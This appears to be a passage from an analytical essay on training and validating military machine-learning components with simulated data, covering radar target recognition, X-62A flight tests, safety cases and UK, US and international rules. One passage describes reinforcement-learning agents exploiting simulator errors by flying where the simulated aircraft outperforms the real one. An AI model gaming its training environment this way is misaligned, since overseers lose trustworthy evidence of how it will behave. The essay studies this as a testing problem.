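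Networks trained on live images can also lose accuracy when the vehicles change slightly. In a 2022 paper, Camus and colleagues trained a network on live images of only one variant each of the T-72 and BMP-2. Its accuracy on the other variants was 72% for the T-72 and 68% for the BMP-2, compared with 93% and 80% on the variants in its training data. Their network trained on simulated images scored 77% and 80% across all the variants. The two approaches used different networks, so the comparison isn't clean, but it suggests that varied simulated data can compete with a narrow set of live images.

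Every MSTAR test image shows one of the ten vehicle types the network was trained to recognize. Because the network must always choose one of those ten, the test can't measure how often it would mistake something else, such as a tractor, for a target. *SAMPLE with a side of MSTAR* (Lewis, Ashby and Zelnio, 2023) extended SAMPLE with unknown vehicles and further variants because accuracy on known types doesn't cover such cases. The MSTAR vehicles also stand in the open near the middle of the image, so the test doesn't measure whether the network can find vehicles or recognize concealed ones.

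As far as the Salsa team knows, all the vehicles stood in the same field. The simulations also reproduced the settings of one known radar. An army knows its own radar's settings, so using them is fair, but it limits the result to one sensor. The group has used the same few thousand images to guide its choices since 2022, including how finely Salsa traces its rays, so some of the improvement may come from tuning to this test.

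The best answer to that worry is a second experiment that the October 2025 paper mentions briefly. The team made training data for other vehicles and another radar without seeing the test images, and reports similar results. The paper gives no figures for these results, so readers can't tell how similar they were.

The remaining errors also matter more for some uses than others. The networks trained on both simulators misclassified 20% of the T-72 images as T-62s. If the two count as one class, "main battle tank", overall accuracy rises to 92%. That would be enough for an analyst locating tanks, but not for one counting the enemy's newer T-72s.

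### When the component flies the aircraft

Small errors can grow in flight control, because each command affects where the aircraft is when the agent (the learned component that flies it) chooses the next one. If a simulator overstates an aircraft's acceleration by 0.5 metres per second squared, the predicted position is 25 metres out after ten seconds and 100 metres out after twenty. A recogniser's mistake on one frame, by contrast, doesn't change the next frame.

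Feedback corrects much of this, because the agent receives the aircraft's actual position and can adjust. Feedback works less well when the simulator left out a delay. An aircraft rolling at 150 degrees per second turns 15 degrees in a tenth of a second, so an agent acting on data that old will overshoot and then correct too far the other way.

The best-known test of such agents used the X-62A VISTA, an F-16 that the US Air Force has modified so that software can fly it. Developers in DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme had begun with dogfights between simulated F-16s. Less than three years later, in December 2022, they loaded their agents into the X-62A, according to DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023). The programme had planned to fly smaller aircraft first but skipped that stage.

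The agents flew a real jet against simulated opponents. Edwards Air Force Base, where the flights took place, describes "constructive AI red-team agents" in the dogfights and a simulated adversary in the long-range engagements flown by a separate Air Force programme. A programme official quoted in Defence Connect's *Artificial intelligence progresses from simulation dogfighting F-16s to real flight* said that there were no major problems but "some differences compared to simulation-based results", which the official presented as normal for a move from virtual to live flight.

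The size of the differences is not public. Edwards Air Force Base later reported more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software over the 21 test flights that led up to the first dogfights between an agent and a human pilot. Many of those lines may have added functions instead of correcting the simulator's errors, so the number is a poor measure of the gap, but it shows that the software kept changing well after it had left the simulator. An official quoted by the Air Force Research Laboratory said that engineers could update agents with flight data and fly them again within hours, and credited this to the aircraft's safety trip system, which stops the experimental software from flying the jet when it exceeds set limits.

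These flights mainly tested the simulated dynamics. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a paper by an experimental test pilot of remotely piloted aircraft, points out that the X-62A did not use real-world sensors and had not faced contested environments or uncooperative adversaries. So differences between simulated and real sensor images could hardly have caused trouble, and engineers can learn little about an enemy who wants to win from a human opponent in an agreed exercise. The paper describes two further programmes meant to go beyond this: AIR, which is to study combat between several aircraft when each has only partial information, and VENOM, which is to use F-16s with their operational equipment.

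The flights announced in 2025 and 2026 add a new task but little new evidence. In February 2026 Lockheed Martin announced that its missile-evasion agents had flown on the X-62A. Its statement, quoted in The Aviationist's *Lockheed Martin Tests Missile Evasion AI on X-62 VISTA* (2026), says that test-pilot students flew the agents in over 100 test points (planned manoeuvres or conditions), with "robust sim-to-real transfer". This is the developer's own account, and the quoted part doesn't give the number of successful attempts. Even 100 independent successes would only show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 3%. The missiles were presumably simulated too, because the aircraft was crewed, so any error in the simulated missile would also have been present in the flight tests.

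A paper published in March 2026 describes a different kind of protection, which the X-62A had carried in September 2024. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) uses a control barrier function, a formula h that is positive as long as the aircraft is in a safe state. The software alters a command as little as possible to satisfy

rate of change of h ≥ −γh,

where γ is a constant that sets how abruptly the software may step in. If h is the height above a minimum altitude and γ is 0.1 per second, the aircraft may descend at up to 100 metres per second when it is 1,000 metres above the minimum, but at only 10 when it is 100 metres above. It can approach the limit but not cross it.

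The software passed all 14 test points, including some in which the pilot deliberately pushed against the limits. Fourteen successes only put the failure rate below about 19%. The tests also didn't show how the software would work with an agent, because a human was flying. The software's advantage is that it relies on a model of how the aircraft responds to commands rather than on what an agent learned in the simulator. That model is much smaller than a simulated battle, and engineers can check it in flight.

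### Remedies and where they fail

Randomising the simulator means varying its settings so widely that the real world falls within the range. In the 2022 MOCEM experiment, this gave accuracy 25 points higher than the worst fixed choice of ground brightness, but only 7 points higher than the best. It is therefore most useful to a team that doesn't know the right setting. Randomising also makes the task harder to learn, which the researchers think is why they needed a larger network. A small drone may not have room for one.

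Randomisation can't vary a setting that the simulator lacks. The Salsa team plans to turn the vehicles' turrets, remove fuel tanks and add trees, so it got its 87% result without these variations.

Feature adaptation changes the recognition network instead. This network converts each image into a list of numbers, called features, and uses them to produce an answer. During training, a second network learns to classify images as simulated or live from their features, and the recognition network is adjusted until the second network can no longer distinguish them. The live images don't need labels. *Domain Adversarial Neural Networks for Domain Generalization* (2021) traces the idea to the Ben-David bound, whose distance term the method reduces.

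Matching the features can cause serious errors if the mix of vehicles differs between the simulated and live images. Suppose half the simulated images show launchers, but only 10% of the live ones do. If the features match perfectly, the recogniser must classify the same share of images as launchers in both sets. A recogniser that classifies the simulated images correctly will therefore classify half the live ones as launchers, and at least 40% of its live classifications will be wrong. The distance has fallen to zero, but λ has risen to offset this, and the team can't measure λ without labels.

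A few labelled live images reduce that risk. *Progressive Multi-Level Alignments for Semi-Supervised Domain Adaptation SAR Target Recognition* (2024) uses very few of them from SAMPLE, along with unlabelled measured images and the simulated copies. A related approach trains a generative model to make simulated images look measured. According to the 2022 MOCEM paper, this has reached almost 95% in radar experiments. But Camus and colleagues had earlier found that such models can't refine images of a vehicle class they were not trained on, so the approach can't be used for a new launcher, where an army most needs it.

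Fine-tuning on a little live data has had mixed results with radar. Raeker, Hill and colleagues (2023), in *Improving SAR ATR using synthetic data via transfer learning*, note that earlier successes mostly transferred general features of radar images, while mismatches between the two kinds of data had held back other attempts to mix them. Ben-David and colleagues calculated how much weight each source should get. Once a team has more than about

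V / A²

live examples, where A is the total divergence between the sources, their theory recommends ignoring the synthetic data altogether, even if the supply is infinite. In their review-based illustration, V is 1,601 and A is 0.715, so the threshold is about 3,130 examples. The exact number means nothing for radar images, but the reasoning carries over. A biased source can only reduce the error to a certain level, and a team with enough live data can get below that level without it.

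The usual problem with fine-tuning on live images is that they cover only some of the cases the network must handle. A team might have live images of six vehicle types and simulated images of twelve. The network can learn to classify anything that looks live as one of the six, much as Shaya's network made errors on the ten vehicles for which it had no steep-angle training images. The team would not notice, because it has no live test images of the other six types.

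Using several simulators helps if their errors differ. Ben-David and colleagues proved that a mixture of sources can resemble the live data more closely than any single source does, and that when it does, the bound on error on live data is tighter. The small, uncertain gain from combining MOCEM and Salsa is consistent with this. But both simulators come from one company, rely on the same approximations about how radar waves behave, and used the same vehicle models. If those models put the bulldozer's blade in the wrong place, both simulators reproduced the error. Photographing the real bulldozer would do more to address that problem than buying a third simulator.

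### Validation by simulation

Developers who use simulators to produce training data may be tempted to use them for testing too. A thousand simulated flights cost almost nothing, injure nobody and can include weather that testers might otherwise wait months for. No army can carry out the thousands of live flights needed to find rare faults.

Testing is circular when the same simulator supplies both the training and test data. A recogniser that has learned to expect a raised bulldozer blade will pass a test in which every blade is raised. Such a test measures only the synthetic error in the bound. More simulated images make that measurement more precise, but they do not help estimate λ or the distance between simulated and live data.

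The 2026 Salsa experiments allow a rough comparison because they tested networks on both the measured MSTAR images and simulated counterparts of all 3,203, made with the same viewing angles and nine kinds of ground. The networks trained on mixed grounds averaged 93.6% accuracy on the simulated images and 87% on the measured ones. A buyer who saw only the simulated result would expect about 6 errors in every 100 images, less than half the 13 found on measured images.

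The team used the simulated tests to compare types of ground, and didn't offer the simulated score as proof of real performance. Networks trained on one type lost almost four points on the others, a comparison that can't be made with MSTAR because it covers a single field. The team also disturbed the test images to imitate the gap between simulated and live data, but it chose the strength of the disturbance itself, and a weaker one would presumably have produced a higher score.

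Defenders of simulation have a good reply, which is that engineers can check the simulator against live trials and then use it to extend them. To do this, they repeat each live trial in the simulator under the same conditions and record how often the results differ. They then correct the simulated error rate:

estimated live error = simulated error + average of (live result − simulated result) over the pairs,

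where each result is 1 for a mistake and 0 for a correct answer. With enough simulated trials, nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the pairs.

Suppose the true live error is 15% and the team can run 200 live trials. Used alone, these trials give a standard error of √(0.15 × 0.85 / 200), or about 2.5 points. If the live and simulated results differ in only 5% of the pairs, the corrected estimate has a standard error of at most √(0.05 / 200), or about 1.6 points. Matching that with live trials alone would take about 510 trials. The simulator therefore saves the team about 300 live trials, which is valuable but reduces the number needed by a factor of only about 2.5. If the results differ in more than about 13% of the pairs, the correction makes the estimate worse than using the live trials alone.

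The calculation holds only if the paired trials are a fair sample of the conditions in which the army will use the component. A simulator checked in summer may be good evidence about another summer field, but its simulation of snow is a guess until someone checks it against flights in snow.

Simulation is much better at finding faults than at showing that there are none. If a recogniser fails in simulated fog, testers can use one live flight to check whether it also fails in real fog, but they learn little from a success unless the simulated fog is realistic. Developers of air-combat agents mostly treat simulation as the first of several stages. Shield AI (2025), a US company whose agents have flown on the X-62A, describes testing them first in simulation, then connected to real aircraft hardware, and then in supervised flight. The middle stage can expose delays that a purely simulated aircraft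 lacks. An Air Force Research Laboratory official likewise called flying the agents "critical" for checking how the simulator differs from live flight.

Checking the simulator once isn't enough for agents that learn by trial and error. Such an agent tries millions of manoeuvres and keeps the ones that earn the highest score in the simulator. If the simulated aircraft can turn slightly more tightly than the real one at some speed, the agent will tend to learn to fly at that speed. The next version of the agent may then fly much of the time in conditions where the simulator is wrong, even though the previous version's simulated results agreed with live flight in 95% of trials. When engineers can replace an agent within hours, they need to repeat at least some of the paired flights each time they do so.

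## What military rules require and what evidence can show

The UK Ministry of Defence has made some of these precautions compulsory in JSP 936 Part 1, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), which applies to every UK defence project that includes AI. Paragraphs 141 to 163 cover a learned component from the first hazard analysis to the finished dataset. In the directive, "must" marks a compulsory rule, and "should" marks good practice that a team has to consider and apply as far as it can.

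### From hazard analysis to dataset

A team must look for hazards that AI introduces, and its analysis should include data failure modes, the ways data can be wrong or missing. For a drone's recogniser, one failure mode might be "lorries under tarpaulins labelled as launchers". The team must report each new hazard to the engineers responsible for the safety of the whole system, since the best fix may be outside the recogniser. Those engineers might, for instance, require a second sensor to confirm a launcher before the weapon can arm.

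Engineers normally break a software requirement into smaller ones until they can trace each to particular lines of code. The directive states that this is often not possible with machine learning. In those cases, the team must instead show that the training algorithm and the data requirements together meet the intent of the original requirement. It must also describe the operating context, including the distributions of the training and test data. For example, a requirement to find tanks in winter becomes partly a requirement on how many training images show snow.

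Paragraph 157 lists four desired properties for data, which the ministry took from a 2021 survey by Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson. Relevant data fit the component's intended behaviour in its ODD. Complete data span the range of possible inputs and take account of real-world distributions. Balanced data give the model enough examples of each class, even if that means including more launchers than a drone would normally encounter. Accurate data reflect the real application closely enough, which includes having correct labels and using sensors that match those on the finished system.

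Completeness and balance can conflict when targets are rare. A team can train on balanced data and verify on a realistic mix. The directive allows this approach but doesn't explicitly describe it.

The directive requires three separate sets of data. Developers fit the model to training data and use test data, which many engineers call validation data, to decide when it has trained enough. A different team then checks the finished model on verification data.

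The advice on how to create these sets is less consistent. It says that when a team splits a single dataset, each part should have the same characteristics as the whole. A random split achieves that, but Shaya's radar experiments showed that it can also hide a recogniser's reliance on the background. The next paragraph of the advice recommends collecting verification data separately where possible, with difficult cases inside, on and beyond the boundary of the ODD. That is much better advice, but a team can ignore it and still meet the compulsory rule by splitting one dataset into three.

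The rule on provenance is firmer. The team must assure and record provenance from collection until the data enter the AI. All data that influence the output must also be under configuration management, with controls proportionate to those on the AI itself. In practice, nobody should be able to change a label without approval, a new version number and a record of the change.

The directive only recommends care with synthetic data. Teams should validate the data by how the model responds to them, because it can rely on features that a person wouldn't notice. An officer's judgment that simulated snow looks convincing is therefore weak evidence that the data are valid. A better check would be to give the network matched pairs of live and simulated images and compare its outputs.

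Most of the compulsory data rules concern how a team handles its data, while most of the rules on data quality are recommendations. A team could mislabel the same lorries in three separate, fully documented and strictly controlled datasets without breaking any compulsory rule on data control. The team must also demonstrate that the component works across the ODD, but that demonstration would appear to succeed if the same annotators had labelled the verification data. The rules probably differ in this way because an auditor can check whether a record exists, but there is no agreed way to certify that a dataset is complete.

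A senior officer's delegates must satisfy themselves that AI or data from abroad, such as Ukraine's frames, meets British policy. The ministry will have to either accept evidence that Ukraine supplies or record the missing evidence as a risk.

### Applying the directive

In the cover note, the ministry calls the directive "the aiming point or ideal end state" and explains that many supporting tools are still in development. It says teams that can't yet comply should understand the risk and plan how they will comply. The ministry also promised to review the directive at least every two years, which made the first review due by November 2026.

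Some of the supporting work has since appeared. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) reports that each of the ministry's component organisations has nominated a senior officer for responsible AI. The law firm Burges Salmon reports that the Defence AI Centre has published a handbook for practitioners, organised around the life cycle of an AI system. Both help people apply the directive, but neither replaces its rules on data.

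In June 2026 Callum Cockburn and Sam Farrow published *AI Assurance in UK Defence*, a systematic reading of JSP 936's requirements that identifies eight areas of difficulty, including the adequacy of evidence and argument, the management of evidence, and how people work with AI. According to PulseAugur's *UK Defence faces AI assurance hurdles with JSP 936 directive*, the paper concludes that the directive is a foundation, but that applying it will take better methods, more guidance and more capable organisations. Because the paper is based on interpreting requirements, it can show where teams are likely to struggle but not how often they do.

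The directive requires a demonstration across the ODD and recommends evidence that the testing was sufficient. For winter conditions, for example, it doesn't state how many snow images are enough or what error rate is tolerable, so a project has to set those numbers itself and persuade an assessor to accept them.

### American rules

The main US policy on autonomous weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, last reissued in 2023. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, as AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026) recounts. It also requires realistic testing, and senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. If learning changes how a system operates, the system must be tested again. The directive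 has no equivalent of the British list of data properties, although it invokes the department's ethical principles, which call for auditable data sources.

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed NSPM-11, a memorandum that gives the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and orders a review every year after that (Mondaq, *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI And Streamline Procurement*). The deadline was 3 September, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon met it. The memorandum also replaces an earlier national security memorandum and its associated guidance (Edwards, 2026, *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive*). It calls for AI systems to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. These are properties of the finished system, and they leave open what developers must show about the training data.

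A further instruction took effect on 8 September. Pentagon projects that use AI to develop software must record the models, versions and significant datasets they used to generate or test that software, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. The instruction seems aimed at coding assistants, and it is debatable whether it also covers the images used to train a recogniser.

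Safety engineers work mainly from MIL-STD-882E, a 2012 system safety standard amended in 2023. They rate how severe an accident could be and how much control the software has over it. The two ratings give an index from 1 (most critical) to 5 (no effect on safety), which sets how thoroughly they must analyse and test the software (the "level of rigour"). For an accident that could kill, the results are as follows.

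| Software's control | Possible example | Index | Required analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous, with no chance to intervene | Drone steering itself in its last seconds | 1 | Requirements, architecture, design and code |
| Semi-autonomous, with time for an independent safeguard to act | Drone with a separate abort system | 1 | Requirements, architecture, design and code |
| Redundant, with several independent safeguards | Weapon that needs agreement from different sensors and an operator | 2 | Requirements, architecture and design |
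| Influential, with a person deciding | Recogniser that marks vehicles for an analyst | 3 | Requirements and architecture |

All four also require in-depth safety testing. In their Navy paper, Nagy and Sivapragasam questioned whether a learned function with an index of 1 could meet the standard. But the weapon isn't banned if the programme fails to complete the analysis. The programme must record the software's contribution to the risk as "high", and a senior official can then accept that risk.

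This gives a developer a strong reason to put a recogniser in the bottom row, where nobody has to analyse its code. Following the Navy paper's advice to give the learned function less authority and add independent checks also moves the recogniser down the table. The move is justified if the checks are real. If the "person deciding" sees only a box marked "launcher" and has a few seconds to object, the index goes from 1 to 3 but the danger hardly changes. The standard's tasks were designed for programmed software, so an engineer could complete those in the bottom row without examining the training data.

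Procurement rules have a similar gap. In *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, Lugo and Davis (2026) took two hypothetical programmes, one for an AI system and one for ordinary software, through the planning stage of the Pentagon's software acquisition process. For each document or decision required of a programme office, they checked whether the guidance gave explicit, partial or no support. The guidance worked well for cybersecurity and for delivering software in small stages, but it gave weak or no direction on managing training data, tracing models, deciding when to retrain and handling a gradual loss of performance.

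Much of the missing advice is in supplementary documents, including the Pentagon's 2024 guidance on testing AI. Lugo and Davis list 20 documents that staff may need to consult, and the core instruction for the software process dates from October 2020. They recommend a branch of that process designed for AI. Their study shows how a conscientious office could follow the core instruction without ever having to decide who checks the labels. It can't show how many real programmes neglect their data, because the scenario was fictional and the ratings involved judgement.

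### A safety case for snow

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. JSP 936 requires teams to include the particular risks of AI in the relevant safety cases. Part of the drone's safety case might rest on the claim that "the recogniser was trained on data adequate for winter use".

Nobody could test that sentence as it stands. In this invented example, the team defines winter use as daylight flights over snow-covered farmland, at 100 to 400 metres, with one type of camera. It includes six vehicle types: tank, infantry fighting vehicle, howitzer, launcher, lorry and tractor. Data are "adequate" if tests in new places show, with 95% confidence, that a recogniser trained on them misidentifies fewer than 10% of the vehicles of each type. That standard may be far too lax for a weapon, but it is clear enough for an assessor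 to reject it on those grounds.

| Supporting claim | Evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The team knows where the images came from | Records and matching hashes for 18,000 frames from 210 flights | A partner supplied a third of the flights and removed the crews' identities |
| The images cover the stated conditions | At least 50 frames, from five or more flights, for every pair of vehicle type, snow depth and altitude band | No frames show half-melted snow |
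| The labels are right | Inspectors compared 600 labels with vehicles parked on a range and found 6 errors | Nobody has inspected the vehicles filmed at the front |
| The simulated snow is useful | Adding rendered images reduced errors on live winter footage | The live footage included only shallow snow |
| The trained model works in new places | 300 verification flights at two sites absent from training, with 6 errors | Friendly crews parked the vehicles and didn't hide them |

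The recogniser made six errors in 300 verification flights, which puts the overall error rate below about 4% with 95% confidence. But in five of them it mistook a lorry for a launcher, and the team flew 50 flights for each type of vehicle. Five errors in 50 are compatible with a true rate of up to 20%, so the claim fails for lorries. It holds for the other types, where one error in 50 gives a limit of about 9% and no errors give about 6%.

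The team rechecks the data and finds that nearly all the launchers filmed in winter had snow on their tarpaulins, while most of the lorries had just left a heated depot. The recogniser has probably learned that snow on a tarpaulin means a launcher. The coverage count didn't reveal this because "snow on the vehicle" wasn't among its conditions. Until the team has filmed lorries that stood outside overnight, it can approve the recogniser for winter use only if a person with another source of information confirms every launcher identification.

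The remaining doubts also add up. If an assessor is 95% sure of each of the five supporting claims, the probability that all five are true could be as low as

1 − 5 × 0.05 = 75%.

By this reasoning, the assessor would need to be 99% sure of each claim to guarantee 95% confidence in the whole argument. Few people could honestly say they are that sure of labels from the front. A plain statement that nobody has inspected those vehicles is more useful to a commander than a precise confidence figure.

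### After retraining or a new enemy vehicle

A safety case applies to one version of a component in one set of conditions. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), written for US defence, therefore divides assurance into preparing, establishing and maintaining it, and requires a plan for maintaining it throughout the system's life. JSP 936 requires monitoring of the component's performance and the conditions around it.

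Suppose in January the enemy introduces a launcher built on an ordinary lorry chassis. The recogniser will assign it to one of its six existing types. The team can't retrain the recogniser overnight, but it can immediately warn units that the vehicle lies outside the approved ODD. The directive requires a demonstration of safe behaviour outside the ODD, which for an analyst's tool might mean passing on the image without an identification. A drone that attacks without a link to its operator has fewer safe options, and the army may have to withdraw it from that part of the front.

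The team then obtains 900 frames of the new launcher and retrains. The records and label checks for the old frames remain valid if the hashes match. The team must recount coverage, because the new type adds a pair with each snow depth and each altitude band. The results of the 300 flights no longer apply to the recogniser in use, because retraining can change every parameter.

JSP 936 requires tests of both old and new behaviour after an update. One reason is catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses something it had learned before when it trains on new examples. The total score may not reveal this. The old version made six errors on the recorded flights, and the new one may also make six but identify the lorries correctly and mistake five tractors for tanks, which is a new danger. The team should therefore compare the two versions flight by flight. Replaying recorded footage through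 a new model is quick, so the team needs new flights mainly for the new vehicle.

Repeated use gradually spoils the verification data, however. Suppose an unsafe version has a 5% chance of passing by luck. If developers submit 20 such versions and the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%.

Results from versions tested on the same flights aren't independent, so the true figure would differ, but the danger remains. The verification team should log every attempt, give developers only limited details of the errors, and regularly replace some of the flights.

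A project should also decide in advance what will trigger retraining. Lugo and Davis found US guidance lacking on this point, among others. Triggers might include a confirmed new vehicle type, a sensor software update, or a month in which more than 5% of frames fall outside the ODD. For some triggers, the project should instead restore the previous version, which is possible only if configuration records link each model to its dataset and both have been kept.

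Contracts have to pay for this work. *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era*, from the US think tank CSIS, warns that a system that tested well can fail six months into use. JSP 936 requires monitoring "at an appropriate rate", but CSIS finds that this requirement has not yet become concrete contract terms. A contract could, for example, require the supplier to replay the verification flights within two days of every update and deliver the results for each vehicle type.

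### International rules

The laws of war already apply to weapons with learned components. Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions obliges a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. A lawyer reviewing the drone would need to know whether it can distinguish military from civilian vehicles, and the evidence would hold only for the conditions tested. The lawyer could reasonably approve the drone for use in summer, but not in winter until engineers solve the lorry problem.

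Article 36 prescribes no method of review, and states don't have to publish the results. The US never ratified the protocol but reviews its weapons as a matter of policy. A 2006 guide from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) also recommends reviewing existing weapons after a modification that alters their function. Retraining a drone to attack a new kind of target seems to qualify, but retraining it on clearer pictures of the same targets is harder to classify because its purpose hasn't changed.

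Governments have spent more than a decade discussing special rules for autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. A conference in Geneva ended on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. A group of government experts now has two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The experts start from a set of possible elements they had already agreed on.

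About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the US, Russia and Israel opposed this, and decisions require the consensus of all 128 parties (Cyprus Mail's *Countries agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (2026)). Before the conference, Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and Stop Killer Robots called for a treaty mandate of only one year (Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026)). Some observers now favour negotiations outside the convention, where a few states couldn't block the result. Such a treaty would be easier to conclude, but the countries that make many of these weapons might not join.

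These talks concern autonomy, which only partly overlaps with machine learning. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) points out that some autonomous weapons don't use AI. A treaty could therefore cover a weapon with hand-written rules but leave out a recogniser that proposes targets to an officer, even though poor training data can mislead the officer.

The ICRC's proposal is the most closely connected to training data. It would ban unpredictable autonomous weapons, as well as those that directly target people. A developer can hardly predict how a recogniser will behave in conditions missing from both its training data and its tests. If states adopted the ban on unpredictable weapons, evidence about data could help determine whether a weapon is legal in a given place. States would first have to agree how much unpredictability to allow, because every learned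 component makes some errors that nobody foresaw.

A separate series of summits on responsible AI in the military domain, known as REAIM, began in The Hague in 2023. The Dutch government also set up a global commission, which published its report, *Responsible by Design*, in September 2025. *Responsible by Design* mainly argues that armed forces should build responsibility into a system from the start. For a learned component, that has to include data collection. The commission can only advise, so its influence depends on whether governments and manufacturers follow its advice.

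Civilian law is stricter about data. Under the EU's AI Act, training, validation and test data for high-risk systems must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. Developers must also document where the data came from and look for gaps and biases. These duties resemble the four properties in JSP 936, but the Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If a border police force used an army's recogniser in its own work, the exclusion would no longer apply. A company that sells to both military and civilian buyers therefore has a commercial reason to keep civilian-standard records from the start.

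### Speed, vagueness and secrecy

Critics can argue that such rules are too slow for war, and a slow review can indeed approve a recogniser that no longer matches the enemy's vehicles. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that the Pentagon's targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, suggests the speed of future warfare may require completely autonomous systems. Officials maintain that a human is always involved in critical decisions.

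Existing rules allow faster approval in some cases. Directive 3000.09 lets a senior official waive its special review, but not the legal review, in cases of urgent military need. For counter-drone systems, a Pentagon memorandum directs officials to treat delay as an operational risk, reuse earlier test data, and grant temporary or conditional approvals where tests support them. Legal reviews should generally take no more than ten days after lawyers receive the information they need (The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*).

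One provision in that memorandum would be risky for learned components. The armed services won't repeat a weapons safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk. This makes sense for a gun, but a retrained recogniser has the same hardware, source code and purpose as before, so an official could easily conclude that nothing material has changed. The Pentagon could prevent this by treating any change in the parameters as a new configuration. It wouldn't need to repeat the whole review each time, since running the retrained model on recorded flights takes little time and would catch some of the worst unexpected errors. The need for speed is a good reason to shorten reviews and limit approvals to well-tested conditions, but not to skip this test.

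The complaint about vagueness is harder to answer. JSP 936 relies on phrases such as "sufficiently accurate" and "an appropriate rate", which a team under pressure can interpret loosely. The ministry replies that AI systems vary too much for it to prescribe how to resolve every difference from ordinary software. This is reasonable, because an error rate that suits a tool for sorting photographs would be unacceptable in a missile. The directive also contains one blunt rule, which forbids teams to adopt an AI system if the uncertainty in assuring it presents too much risk.

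Standards for ordinary safety software are more specific, with tables that prescribe which checks to make at each level of risk. A regulator might want to write similar tables for training data. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022), from the ExamAI project, explains the difficulty. The checks for AI should be as effective as the existing checks are for programmed software, but safety standards contain no measure of effectiveness for comparing the two. A table written now would be easy to enforce, but it might make teams spend their time on the wrong checks.

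A project can make a vague rule precise in its own safety case, as the winter example did with its 10% limit. But the developers, who want approval, usually propose the limit, so someone independent has to be able to challenge it. Such people are scarce. techUK's *Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security* describes a study by two British research centres, based on interviews and focus groups, which found that various factors limit both the supply of and demand for AI assurance services. Until that changes, the vagueness objection is largely right about enforcement, because two assessors could reach opposite conclusions about the same dataset and both could defend them under the directive.

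Secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to check whether anyone follows the rules. JSP 936 requires a model trained on classified data to have at least the same classification as that data. The directive's second part includes a toolkit for assessing ethical risks, which was not publicly available as of July 2025 (*Supporting Resources*). A newspaper or a foreign government therefore can't find out whether a British recogniser was trained on data from snowy conditions, and Britain has the most reason to withhold that information from an enemy.

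Outsiders face different obstacles. An independent assessor with a security clearance can inspect the labels, and a parliamentary committee could hear the results in private. An ally can receive signed summaries of a dataset without the images. An adversary could inspect a drone and still learn little about how it will behave, because its owner could load a different model the next day. Any treaty limit on training data would be far harder to verify than a limit on the number of missiles.

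States have nevertheless long accepted laws of war that they can't verify in advance. Nobody inspects how a foreign army teaches its soldiers to recognise civilians, yet investigators can examine what those soldiers did, and courts sometimes punish them for it. Dataset records could also help investigators after an attack on a civilian lorry. If the army had lodged hashes of its dataset and test results with a trusted third party before the attack, investigators could rely on the original files to learn whether the developers knew that the recogniser mistook lorries for launchers in snow. The army would still have to agree to open those files.
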